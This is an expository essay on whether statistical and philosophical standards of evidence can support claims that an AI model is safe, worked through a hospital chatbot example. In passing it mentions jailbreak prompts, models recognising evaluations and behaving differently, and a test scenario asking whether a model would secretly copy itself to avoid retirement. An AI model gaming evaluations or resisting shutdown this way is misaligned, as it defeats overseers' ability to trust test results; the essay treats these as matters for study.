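# Can scientific methods of appraisal warrant claims that an AI model is safe?

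## What does it mean to say that an AI model is safe, and to have warrant for saying it?

The AI models that now answer questions, write software and operate computers are neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions. A developer sets a network's numerical parameters, called weights, by training it on data instead of writing rules by hand. Before releasing a new model, the developer usually tests it for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, then publishes some of the results with a judgement that the model is safe enough to use. Customers, regulators and the public mostly have to decide whether to believe that judgement without running the tests themselves.

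Scientists face a similar problem whenever a colleague announces a result. Over several centuries, they and the philosophers who study them have developed standards for telling well-supported claims from badly supported ones. It is unclear whether those standards carry over to the claim that a model is safe, partly because that claim is incomplete.

### The parts of a safety claim

ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international guide for people who write safety standards, defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Any risk is the risk of a particular harm, to someone, at some rate. Khlaaf and Myers West use this definition to criticize the AI industry in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They argue that nobody can assess "general" safety, because the task has no boundary. Aviation authorities, for example, certify a particular design against particular airworthiness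 requirements and have no procedure for certifying vehicles in general. The paper is about military AI and is openly hostile to developers' own safety frameworks, but a reader can accept this argument without sharing its politics.

Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot to answer its pharmacists' questions about drug interactions. A checkable safety claim might be that this model, with the hospital's instructions and filters, will not endorse a dangerous combination in more than 1 of every 100,000 answers to pharmacists between January and June. The claim specifies a system, a use, a harm, a tolerated rate and a period, and dropping any of these would change it or make it uncheckable. The use matters because patients at home ask different questions from pharmacists. The period matters because the model may change. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case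 Construction for AI Systems* that many applications run on a model that another company maintains and may update without notice, so the hospital cannot freeze the configuration it tested. Without the rate, the claim becomes either "never", which is probably false and which no finite run of tests could establish, or "rarely", which is too vague to check.

Other industries state the acceptable rate of failure or harm as a number. Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce the scale of safety integrity levels, on which a protective system at the lowest level may fail 1 to 10 per cent of the times it is needed, and one at the highest level 0.001 to 0.01 per cent. For nuclear power, Chauncey Starr, a founder of risk analysis, proposed an upper limit of about one death a year per 10,000 people. Khlaaf and Myers West contrast these figures with the AI developers' proposed claim that a model will not cause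 "large-scale catastrophe", which includes no number and no definition of catastrophe.

Tests can measure how often a system fails, but they cannot determine what failure rate is acceptable. Starr held that in a democracy the technologist's role ends with measuring the risk, and Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI developers now both measure the risk and decide how much of it to tolerate.

### Four kinds of claim

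Two developers can agree on all five parts and still give different reasons why the harm will not happen. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers might justify the safety of advanced systems, illustrates these reasons with a robber who does not steal a diamond. He may be an infant and unable to steal it, he may not be inclined to steal, or he may be in jail. Similarly, a developer can claim that its model cannot do the harm, that the model is not inclined to do it, or that safeguards such as monitoring and isolation would stop it.

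Another kind of safety claim is comparative, namely that releasing a model adds little risk because people can already get the same thing elsewhere. Lee and colleagues call this reasoning "no worse than baseline". They note as a weakness that the baseline is often an existing human or automated system that nobody formally certified.

*Safety Cases* lists one more argument, deference, in which a credible AI adviser vouches that the diamond is secure. Deference is a way of coming to believe one of the other claims, but it doesn't add another explanation of why the diamond is secure.

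Each of these claims needs different evidence and can fail in a different way. A filter's excellent record does not make a model safe if thieves copy the weights and run the model without the filter. A claim that a model adds little risk depends mostly on facts about the rest of the world, which can change while the model stays the same. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expected developers to begin by arguing that their models lack dangerous capabilities, because methods for testing this are relatively well established. It expected that argument to stop working as models crossed thresholds of dangerous capability. Developers would then need claims about dispositions and safeguards, for which the paper found no well-established methods.

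### What a model did and what it can do

Even the claim that a model cannot do something is harder to support than it looks. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) says that the field lacks a rigorous conception of capability, and distinguishes the claim that a capability is completely absent from the claims that it is partly or robustly present. A model that usually fails a test does not have the capability robustly, but it may still have it partly, which is enough for some harms.

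Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, base their definition of a model's capabilities on an old idea about human abilities, that a person can do something if she would succeed if she tried. On their definition, a model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X across many instances of the task whenever its output is best explained as directed at X. Background conditions are everything around the weights, including the wording of the prompt, the method for picking each next word, and any filters.

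"Directed at X" replaces "trying to do X" without assuming that the model has a mind. Harding and Sharadin propose to test for it by changing the input. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it was adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, and should stay the same when the question asks for "the sum of 23 and 34". But if the prompt had begun with an instruction to output 57 whatever the question, the model would still answer 57 to 24 + 34, so its correct answer to the original question would be no evidence that it can add.

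The testing procedure built on this discards every output on which the model was not trying and scores only the rest. If a tester asks a model 1,000 times for help making a toxin and the model refuses every time, the procedure discards all 1,000 outputs, and the tester learns nothing about whether the model could have helped. The refusals are evidence about what the model is disposed to do, which is a different claim from what it is able to do.

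The definition also makes it harder to show that a model cannot do X than to show that it can. A tester needs only one set of conditions in which the model reliably does X to show that it can, but has to rule out all such conditions, including prompts that nobody has written yet, to show that it cannot. Changing the conditions does matter in practice. Harding and Sharadin cite cases in which models performed better when testers added worked examples to a prompt, asked for step-by-step reasoning, or changed how the software splits text into pieces. "Jailbreak" prompts also get answers to questions that models otherwise refuse.

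They apply the same analysis to two common safety measures, reinforcement learning from human feedback and content filters. The first trains a model towards outputs that human raters prefer. They argue that for most capabilities this changes how often the model tries to do the harmful thing, but not its chance of succeeding when it tries. Their argument rests partly on the fact that a little further training easily undoes the effect. Even a perfect content filter only masks the ability, because the model can still do the harm even if the model and filter together cannot. On this account, a developer that points to either measure has supported the claim that the model would not do the harm or would be stopped, but not the claim that it cannot do it.

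The account has gaps, some of which Harding and Sharadin concede. If training worked so well that no prompt could get the model to try, most people would say the ability had gone, yet "if it tried, it would succeed" might still be true. Memorisation also causes difficulty. Harding and Sharadin do not count reciting a memorised answer as a general ability, which seems right for arithmetic, but somebody who wants a recipe for poison does not care whether the model worked it out or remembered it. They do allow for a narrower ability, specific to one deployment, that recitation can satisfy, and this is usually the sense of "can" that a safety claim needs.

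### Testing the model and testing the system

Claims about a model's dispositions also extend beyond the test. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, examine the common practice of describing a situation to a model and asking what it would do. In their example, the model reads that its developer will retire its weights tomorrow and has to say whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent, meaning a model inside software that feeds it information and carries out its commands, would have to infer the planned retirement from an email about an upgrade, mixed in with lunch plans, fire-safety policies and file listings.

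An evaluator who uses a questionnaire to predict an agent's behaviour has to assume that the bare model's answers carry over to the model with its software, and that behaviour carries over from one situation to another. Psychologists require a questionnaire for extraversion to correlate with people's extraverted behaviour, rather than taking the link for granted. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and the question open.

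Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) make the point more generally in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*. They write deployed behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model's weights, S is the scaffolding around the model (the prompt, memory, tools and interface), and C is the context (who uses the system, for what, and under whose oversight). They imagine two clinical services built on identical weights. One passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns its first reply. The other makes the model ask about history, medication and allergies before it recommends anything. Testing M alone cannot distinguish the two services, so it cannot establish how either will behave unless S and C are fixed or make no difference.

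They support this with an audit and an experiment. In the audit, two outside coders read the documentation of 16 benchmarks (standard test sets) and scored how explicitly each one measures eight aspects of interaction, from 0 for absent to 2 for explicitly measured. The coders agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. None of the benchmarks scored whether a model's output helps the user to check it, and only one gave even partial credit for letting users steer how the model reaches its answer. The authors accept that a rubric from another research tradition would have produced a different audit. The audit also included no tests of whether a model can help build weapons or break into computers, so it provides little evidence about the tests behind the most serious safety claims.

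The experiment changed only the instructions given to three models. Each model answered 15 medical, legal and technical prompts under four sets of instructions, called scaffolds. Two coders scored the 180 transcripts without knowing which scaffold had been used. One scaffold told the model to state its assumptions and uncertainty and to offer ways of checking the answer. On prompts that left out something important, this scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.7's average score for helping users check from 0.42 to 2.00, the maximum. GPT-4o scored 0.33 under every scaffold, and Llama 4 Scout responded only weakly.

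This small study used 12 such prompts for each model and scaffold, and it measured helpfulness in checking answers, not harm. Its addition to the formula is that the effect of S depends on M, so a developer who shows that a safeguard works on one model cannot assume that it will work on the next.

The strongest case for model-level tests, which the authors consider, is that they are cheap, repeatable and comparable between laboratories. They answer that laboratories should standardise and report the scaffolds, so that "model M is aligned" becomes a claim only about M under scaffold S in context C. They do not discuss the exception of a model that could not do a particular harm under any scaffold in any context, which would make it unnecessary to test the scaffolds one by one. But this is the most demanding sense of "cannot", and scaffolds can add abilities. Harding and Sharadin suggest treating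 a model with a sufficiently complex scaffold as a new model.

### Warrant

The hospital's complete claim about its chatbot could be true even if the hospital had no good reason to believe it. Warrant is whatever makes it reasonable to hold a claim, given the available evidence and how people obtained it. A developer that releases a model without testing it has no warrant for calling it safe, even if the model happens to be harmless. How much warrant is enough to act on depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

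Bayes' theorem gives a rule for how evidence should change a probability. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds here are the probability that the model is unsafe divided by the probability that it is safe, where "unsafe" means that the safety claim is false. The prior odds are the odds before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the model is unsafe, divided by its probability if the model is safe. The further this ratio falls below 1, the more strongly the evidence supports the safety claim.

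Suppose, using invented numbers, that the hospital initially puts the chance that the chatbot exceeds its permitted error rate at 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4. The chatbot then passes a test that safe systems pass 95 per cent of the time and unsafe ones 19 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.19 / 0.95 = 0.2, so the posterior odds are 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, or 1 to 20. The chance that the chatbot is unsafe has fallen to just under 5 per cent.

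Then the hospital learns that the vendor had trained the chatbot on the test's own questions, so an unsafe system would have passed 76 per cent of the time. The test report is unchanged, but the ratio is now 0.8, the posterior odds are 1 to 5, and the chance that the chatbot is unsafe is about 17 per cent.

Evidence confirms a claim when it makes the claim more probable, which is the least demanding of the scientific standards. A severe test is one the claim would probably have failed if it were false. A novel prediction is about a result that nobody used to build the theory, and many scientists give it more credit than a good fit to results already known. Unification means explaining many different facts with the same few principles. Replication means repeating all of a study, or its essential parts, to see whether the result holds.

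### Theories and artefacts

Scientists and philosophers developed these standards mainly for general theories about natural phenomena that do not respond to being studied. Nguyen, in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, uses the example of gravity, which acts at the Earth's surface and also keeps the Moon in orbit, so a theory developed in one place makes predictions far away. He finds few theories that apply so widely in deep learning, the technique behind current models. Scaling laws are among the exceptions. They predict a network's error at the end of training from its size, its data and the computing power used to train it. These laws hold over many orders of magnitude, but the hospital cannot use a training error to work out how often a model will give dangerous drug advice.

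A safety claim is about a particular model, and that model changes. Lee and colleagues stress that developers discover what a model can do after training it, and that further training or new scaffolding can alter the risks again. Evaluation can also lead to changes in the model, whereas measuring a planet's orbit does not move the planet. Nguyen observes that evaluation has become a main way of improving the AI system being evaluated. A developer who finds a failure, trains it away and repeats the test is then testing a model that the test helped to shape. The model may also recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and perhaps behave differently as a result.

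The party claiming that a model is safe is usually also selling it. Physicists want their theories to be right too, but their rivals can run the experiments themselves. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI developers with a stake in the outcome choose both the risk thresholds and the assessments, under corporate secrecy and without independent scrutiny.

Drug companies also test what they sell, and Nguyen notes that medicine gets reliable results from treatments whose mechanisms researchers only partly understand. But a drug sold next year will contain the same compound that was tested in the trial, while an AI developer may release a very different model under the same name as the one it tested. Models are easier to study than drugs in one respect, because anyone with the weights can copy a model exactly, run the same input a thousand times and change one word at a time. When a model is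 closed, meaning that its developer keeps the weights and offers access only through its own service, outsiders cannot do this unless the developer lets them.

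## How strongly does a clean test record confirm that a model is safe?

Suppose the hospital asks its chatbot 520 test questions and none of the answers endorses a dangerous combination of drugs. The size is realistic, since AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, contains 520 prompts. The chatbot might never make this mistake, or it might make it once in every thousand answers and have passed by luck. The strength of the evidence for safety depends on which failure rates the clean record makes implausible.

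### Zero failures in n trials

If the chatbot fails on a fraction p of questions, and each question is an independent draw from the same source, the probability of n answers without a failure is (1 − p)^n. At a failure rate of 1 in 100, the chance of 520 clean answers is about 0.5 per cent, so the hospital can more or less rule out that rate. At 1 in 1,000, the chance is 59 per cent, so a chatbot that fails that often would probably still pass the test.

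Statisticians usually draw the line at the rate that would have produced a clean record only 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives:

95% upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For 520 clean answers the bound is 0.57 per cent, or about 1 in 174. A chatbot with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing. This does not mean that the failure rate has a 95 per cent probability of being below the bound, because that probability would depend on what the hospital believed beforehand.

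The same rule gives the number of answers a test needs to support a claim. The hospital wanted fewer than 1 dangerous answer in 100,000, which requires about 300,000 answers with no dangerous ones. A claim of fewer than 1 in a million requires about 3 million, or about 4.7 million if one answer is dangerous.

Rates this low matter because people use these systems so much. A service that gives 10 million answers a day and fails once in a million will fail about ten times a day. At a failure rate of 0.57 per cent, which 520 clean answers cannot rule out, it would fail about 57,000 times a day. Aviation has the same problem on a smaller scale. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the requirement that critical aircraft systems fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Across 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, that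 rate still leaves about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure.

### How far a clean record moves the odds

The hospital also wants to know how much more probable the record makes its safety claim. Kaur (2026) answers this with the likelihood ratio in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. The paper is a July 2026 preprint, and Kaur works at the research arm of APIsec, a security vendor that sells testing. The company may gain if readers conclude that ordinary benchmarks are inadequate, but anyone can check the paper's arithmetic.

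Kaur compares two hypotheses, that the model fails at an unacceptable rate p_u and that it fails at an acceptable rate p_s. For a clean record of n trials:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n

Most of the examples set the acceptable rate at half the unacceptable one. With 520 clean prompts, an unacceptable rate of 0.001 and an acceptable rate of 0.0005, the ratio is 0.77. If the hospital initially gave its chatbot a 20 per cent chance of being unsafe, the clean record would lower this to about 16 per cent. With rates of 0.01 and 0.005, the ratio is 0.07, and the same record would lower the chance from 20 per cent to below 2 per cent. The table gives the number of clean prompts needed at different rates. Its last two columns compare each rate with half that rate.

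| Unacceptable rate | To bring the 95% bound down to this rate | To halve the odds that the model is unsafe | To cut those odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 138 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,386 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 13,862 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 138,629 | 460,514 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.0 million | 1.4 million | 4.6 million |

The record would still be weak evidence if the two hypotheses were further apart. If the alternative is a chatbot that never fails, the ratio falls from 0.77 to 0.999^520, or 0.59, so the record still does not halve the odds.

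Kaur defines the "evidential ceiling" of an evaluation as the most that one result can shift the odds within a fixed testing budget. If nobody can run more than 100,000 independent trials, no clean record can halve the odds when the unacceptable rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. The rate in the hospital's claim is just below that threshold. For harms this rare, Kaur recommends that the field stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence. However, Kaur assumes the limit of 100,000 trials and does not derive it from the cost of testing.

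One failure can be stronger evidence than a clean record. In a test of 520 prompts, with an unacceptable failure rate of 0.001 and an acceptable rate of 0.0005, a single failure multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 1.54, while a clean record divides them by 1.3. If the acceptable rate stays at half the unacceptable rate, the two results are equally strong when the unacceptable rate is about 1 in 750, and the failure is stronger at lower rates. At 1 in 100,000, a failure almost doubles the odds, while a clean record lowers them by about a quarter of one per cent.

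Kaur finds that if an unsafe model fails on 1 per cent of prompts, a clean record provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. This is correct but easy to misread, because at that rate a single failure is also evidence for the *safer* hypothesis. In 520 prompts, the unsafe model would fail about five times and a safer one two or three times. Kaur notes this reversal, which starts at a failure rate of about 1 in 375, but leaves it out of the abstract. A failure is also only modest evidence because Kaur allows the "safe" model half as many failures as the unsafe one. If the safety claim allowed 1 failure in 100,000 and the alternative was 1 in 1,000, one failure in 520 prompts would multiply the odds that the model is unsafe by about 60.

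### Tests that tell safe models from unsafe ones

Red teams attack a model to see whether they can make it misbehave, and they often report the share of attacks that succeed. Kaur argues that the figure that matters is instead how much more often an attack succeeds against unsafe models than against acceptable ones. Suppose an expert campaign gets a dangerous answer from 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, about the same as for 4,400 clean prompts when the unacceptable rate is 1 in 1,000.

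If the campaign also "succeeds" against 85 per cent of acceptable models, perhaps because the scorers mark any mention of an overdose as dangerous, the ratio for a failed campaign is 0.10/0.15, or 0.67. Five failed campaigns would then be slightly weaker evidence of safety than one failed campaign by the more discriminating team, although both teams succeed against 90 per cent of unsafe models.

These percentages are invented, but the sample sizes and ratios follow correctly from Kaur's formulas. One caption wrongly gives the difference in evidence between these two kinds of campaign as two orders of magnitude. On the paper's logarithmic scale, the difference is a factor of about five per campaign.

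Testers can estimate the 90 per cent figure only by running the campaign on a model they know to be dangerous (a positive control). According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build such models but hardly ever publish how often their tests detect them. The rate for acceptable models is even harder to estimate, because testers would need a model they already knew to be safe. A campaign also counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because the expert chooses each prompt based on the last answer.

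*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) treats the problem as a conventional hypothesis test. The evaluator sets a threshold success rate, runs n trials, and counts the successes. The evaluator concludes that the model's rate is below the threshold only if so few successes would be improbable for a model at the threshold. When there are no successes, the calculation is the same as for the upper bound. Unlike Kaur's method, the test doesn't need a figure for how often a safe model fails, but it also doesn't give a probability that the model is safe.

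They add a sequential version, in which the evaluator checks after each trial whether the evidence is already sufficient. When the capability is absent, this version needs up to 40 per cent fewer trials on average. That helps with a test of 3,000 trials, but a test of 3 million would still need at least 1.8 million on average. They also correct for testing many capabilities at once, because each additional claim is another chance to be wrong. With the simplest correction, an evaluator who makes separate claims about ten capabilities at a 1 per cent threshold needs 528 clean trials for each, instead of 299.

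Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations were too small to support the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. Even a large enough evaluation would cover only the conditions the evaluators tried.

### When the trials are alike, or unlike real use

All these numbers are correct only if the prompts are independent. Test writers often produce many prompts from a few templates, and a model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse the others. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation within families. If the 520 prompts came in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, they would count as about 153 independent prompts, and the upper bound would rise from 0.57 per cent to roughly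 2 per cent.

Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's 2023 report on its model Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and counted four prompts on which the model gave a response worse than a fixed refusal. It did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were bad, though for one of the four prompts about half were. Readers can therefore estimate how many prompts can produce a harmful response, but not how many responses are harmful, which is what users would experience.

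The calculations also assume that the test resembles real use. Without some reason to think so, a clean record sets no limit on the failure rate in use, because the failures could all lie in questions the test left out. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 questions that real users had put to chatbots. Prompts within the benchmarks were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real questions. Some difference is to be expected, since the benchmarks imitate attackers and most users are not attackers. Checking how well the benchmarks imitate attackers would require a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none.

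Littlewood and Strigini explain why making a test harder than real use works badly for software. Mechanical engineers can load a structure with more than it will ever carry, because a beam that holds ten tonnes will hold five. But software fails on specific and unobvious combinations of events, and there is usually no single quantity like weight for a tester to increase. A chatbot that resists an elaborate attack may still give a dangerous answer to a plainly worded question.

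Attackers may also have better tools than the testers. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of a set of buffer overflows, a type of software vulnerability. When another team ran the same model inside better scaffolding, it exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, conclude that evaluations can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but never an upper bound.

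That conclusion is too strong for some claims. If the hospital keeps the software around its chatbot unchanged and only wants to know how often pharmacists will get a bad answer, testing the chatbot on a random sample of their questions provides an upper bound on that rate. The difficulty arises when the claim covers anything that anyone might do with the model. *Declare and Justify* (2024) proposes that developers who make such claims should have to state and justify their assumptions, including that the evaluators have thought of all the relevant threats, that a model which fails the test task would also fail the dangerous one, and that the evaluators have drawn out the model's full ability. A model that recognises the test and behaves differently would undermine the last assumption.

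### Why engineers cannot test for very low failure rates

Software engineers ran into these limits decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini imagine a program that has run for t hours without failing and that fails at a constant but unknown rate λ per hour. The probability of surviving those t hours is e^(−λt). To represent an observer with no idea of the rate, they treat every value of λ as equally plausible beforehand. Bayes' theorem then gives λ the probability density t·e^(−λt). Averaging the chance of surviving another s hours over that density gives:

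P(no failure in the next s hours) = t / (t + s)

When s equals t, this probability is one half, so a program that has run for t hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another t. An observer who wants an even chance of a billion failure-free hours must first observe a billion. Similarly, if the hospital regards every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely before testing, 520 clean answers give it about an even chance that the next 520 will be clean, and about a 5 per cent chance that the next 10,000 will be.

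Littlewood and Strigini admit that this starting point is unrealistic because it takes absurdly high failure rates seriously. So they consider an observer with real prior beliefs who wants to be 50 per cent confident that a program will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only a thousand. In one of their examples, the observer must already be 46 per cent confident before the test, because a thousand hours without failure adds only four percentage points.

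In the same year, Butler and Finelli worked out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long such tests would take. They worked at NASA, where a flight system might need a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once in about 10 billion hours. Testers would wait on average over a million years for a failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 at once. Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

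Developers who fix each failure they find still need long testing to show that the remaining failures are rare. Littlewood and Strigini report data from a command and control system whose developers fixed faults as they appeared. After 40 failures, the total time on test was 22 times the average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. Testing exposes the faults that cause frequent failures first, so each further improvement takes proportionally longer. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and developers can only become confident that it hasn't by running the software again for a long time. A developer who retrains a model after each failure faces the same problems.

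Part of this argument does not apply to AI models, because a developer can run thousands of copies of a chatbot at once and a short answer takes seconds. Butler and Finelli similarly allowed that a system that receives one input a month in use, but that testers can check in a tenth of a second, could be tested to their standard in 16 days. A large AI company could run three million test questions, even if the hospital could not.

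A test with three million answers also needs a reliable way to mark them. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, wrote that fast computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but that doubts about the test equipment and the "oracle", the means of judging whether an output is correct, then became more important. If an automatic marker wrongly flags 1 good answer in 10,000, it will raise about 300 false alarms in 3 million answers, and people will have to read them all. If it misses one type of error completely, no number of clean answers is evidence about that type. Littlewood and Strigini also rejected other writers' claim that they had proposed a fixed limit on what anyone can show, such as a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. They said the limit depends on the system and on the evidence available about it.

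### Adding what engineers know about the design

The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars. Strigini (2021) cites a calculation by the research organisation RAND that it would take 275 million miles of test driving to show, with 95 per cent confidence, a fatality rate of about one per 100 million miles. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) argue that such calculations leave out everything engineers know about a car before it goes on the road. If the design gives strong grounds to expect the car to be safe, less road testing is needed to confirm it.

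But prior assumptions can influence the conclusion too much. Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its chatbot never makes the dangerous error. It must also decide how likely the various failure rates are if the chatbot does make the error. If it spreads the other 50 per cent evenly over all rates from 0 to 1, 520 clean answers raise its confidence that the chatbot never makes the error to 99.8 per cent. If it instead puts the other 50 per cent on a rate of 1 in 100,000, the same answers raise its confidence to only 50.1 per cent. The two results differ because of the assumed failure rates, which an assessor may not have thought about.

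Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, deals with this by always taking the worst case. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, explain the basic version. The assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε, which is stricter than the required bound b. Many prior distributions fit that statement, and the method uses whichever one leaves the least confidence in b after the test. For a clean record, this is the prior that puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above b, where an unsafe system is hardest to tell from a safe one. The result is:

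odds that the rate exceeds b = [(1 − θ)/θ] × [(1 − b)/(1 − ε)]^n

The second factor is the likelihood ratio that Kaur uses, with b as the unacceptable rate and ε as the acceptable one. Suppose the hospital is 90 per cent confident that its chatbot fails no more than once in a million answers, and needs 95 per cent confidence that it fails no more than once in 100,000. It would then need about 83,000 clean answers, compared with 300,000 under the simple upper bound. If it starts with only 50 per cent confidence, it needs about 327,000, so the prior knowledge does not reduce the number of clean answers required.

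This version still assumes independent trials. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) warns that ignoring even slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, make a claim dangerously optimistic. The paper therefore lets the assessor doubt independence. An assessor who starts with too little confidence will then eventually lose more as clean tests accumulate, and in some cases a clean record gives less confidence than a record with a few failures. A long unbroken run of successes may mean that the system is reliable, but it may also mean that successes and failures cluster and the tests happened to fall within a cluster of successes. Isolated failures among many successes make the second explanation less likely.

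So the method needs a well-founded θ, and probably no one has one for a large neural network. Zhao, Salako and colleagues observe in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) that machine learning rules out most of the established ways of gaining assurance. An engineer can inspect a conventional program's design and reason about what each part does, but cannot do this with weights set by training. Zhao and colleagues conclude that even with good prior knowledge, some reliability targets will remain too high to verify in practice.

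A developer might point to its earlier models instead. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded n times out of n. Starting from ignorance, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so after five safe models the sixth would still have a 1 in 7 chance of being unsafe. This assumes that the sixth model resembles the other five, and Littlewood and Strigini note that nobody has a good measure of similarity even for ordinary software. It also assumes that the first five really were safe at the required rate, which the developer would have had to establish.

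Engineers have better prior knowledge of the simple parts around a network than of the network itself. Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the system around a computer so that nobody has to rely on ultra-reliable software. They cite British nuclear guidelines under which assessors never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. The hospital could check every answer against a conventional database of dangerous drug combinations before a pharmacist sees it. Engineers know how to inspect and test a database, and the chatbot would then only have to meet a much more modest target. The check would work only when it recognised the drugs in the chatbot's answer, so the hospital would still have to test how often the check missed a misspelt name or a combination described without naming the drugs.

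## Does passing a test count if the model may know it is being tested?

The hospital's 520 error-free answers support its safety claim only if an unsafe chatbot would probably have got at least one of the questions wrong. An unsafe chatbot could pass by luck, but this becomes less likely as the test gets longer. If it can tell a test from real use, it might also pass by behaving well only during the test, and a longer test does not reduce that risk.

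### Severe tests

The idea that passing a test counts for little unless the test was hard to pass goes back to the philosopher Karl Popper. As Norton explains in *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism*, Popper thought that nobody could justify inferring a theory from observations, so scientists could only propose theories, test their predictions and discard the theories whose predictions failed. According to *Popper's Deductivism* (1959), an extract from his *Logic of Scientific Discovery*, tests can refute a theory or "corroborate" it but never confirm it.

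Refutation works badly for claims about rates. A single dangerous answer refutes the claim that the hospital's chatbot never gives one, but not the claim that it gives fewer than one in 100,000, because the hospital may have happened to see one of the rare cases. *Possibility-theoretic statistical inference offers performance and probativeness assurances* (2023) makes the same point about statistical hypotheses in general, which limited data cannot refute by Popper's strict standard.

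Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, adapted Popper's idea to cover such claims. In Mayo's *Error Statistics and Learning From Error* (1997), a claim passes a severe test if the data fit it and the test would very probably have given a worse fit had the claim been false. The hospital's test was therefore a severe test of the claim that its chatbot fails less than once in 100 answers, but not of the claim that it fails less than once in 1,000. A chatbot that fails once in 1,000 answers would probably have passed too.

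Mayo doesn't insist on calculating these probabilities. She thinks the strongest arguments of this kind often show that an error could escape several well-understood methods of detection only in extraordinary circumstances.

Severity also depends on things that a published result may leave out. According to *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* (2024), Mayo objected that Popper looked only at the hypothesis and the data, and she requires an audit of the whole testing process, including any unreported parts. Suppose an unsafe chatbot has a 19 per cent chance of passing any one test. If the vendor runs five independent tests and publishes only the best result, the chance of a published pass rises to 65 per cent.

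### The base-rate objection

Colin Howson, a Bayesian philosopher, objected that a claim can pass a severe test and still be very probably false. *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?* (Dethier 2025) gives a version of his example. One person in 1,000 has a disease, and the test for it is wrong 5 per cent of the time, both for people who have the disease and for people who don't. Out of 100,000 people chosen at random, 100 have the disease and 95 of them test positive, but so do 4,995 of the 99,900 healthy people. A person who tests positive therefore has only a 1.9 per cent chance of having the disease. Yet the claim that this person has the disease has passed a test that it would have failed 95 per cent of the time if it were false.

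By the same arithmetic, if only one AI model in 1,000 were safe, a model that passed a safety test with these error rates would still have a 98 per cent chance of being unsafe.

Mayo replies that statisticians designed severe tests for claims that have no known base rate. She would use Bayes' theorem for a person picked at random from a population with a known rate of disease. Dethier checked her reply against the founders of classical statistics and modern textbooks, and concludes that Mayo is right and that Howson misunderstood the theory.

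Bayesians can still object that severity is not what people want to know. Mayo answers that scientists want to know how well a claim has been probed. Dethier finds some support for her in a lottery with 10,000 tickets. You can be 99.99 per cent sure that your ticket will lose, but you would be just as sure if it were the winning ticket, so your belief doesn't track the truth. Many philosophers think that knowledge requires such tracking. The example doesn't settle the dispute, as Dethier accepts, but it shows that a high probability and a good test are different things.

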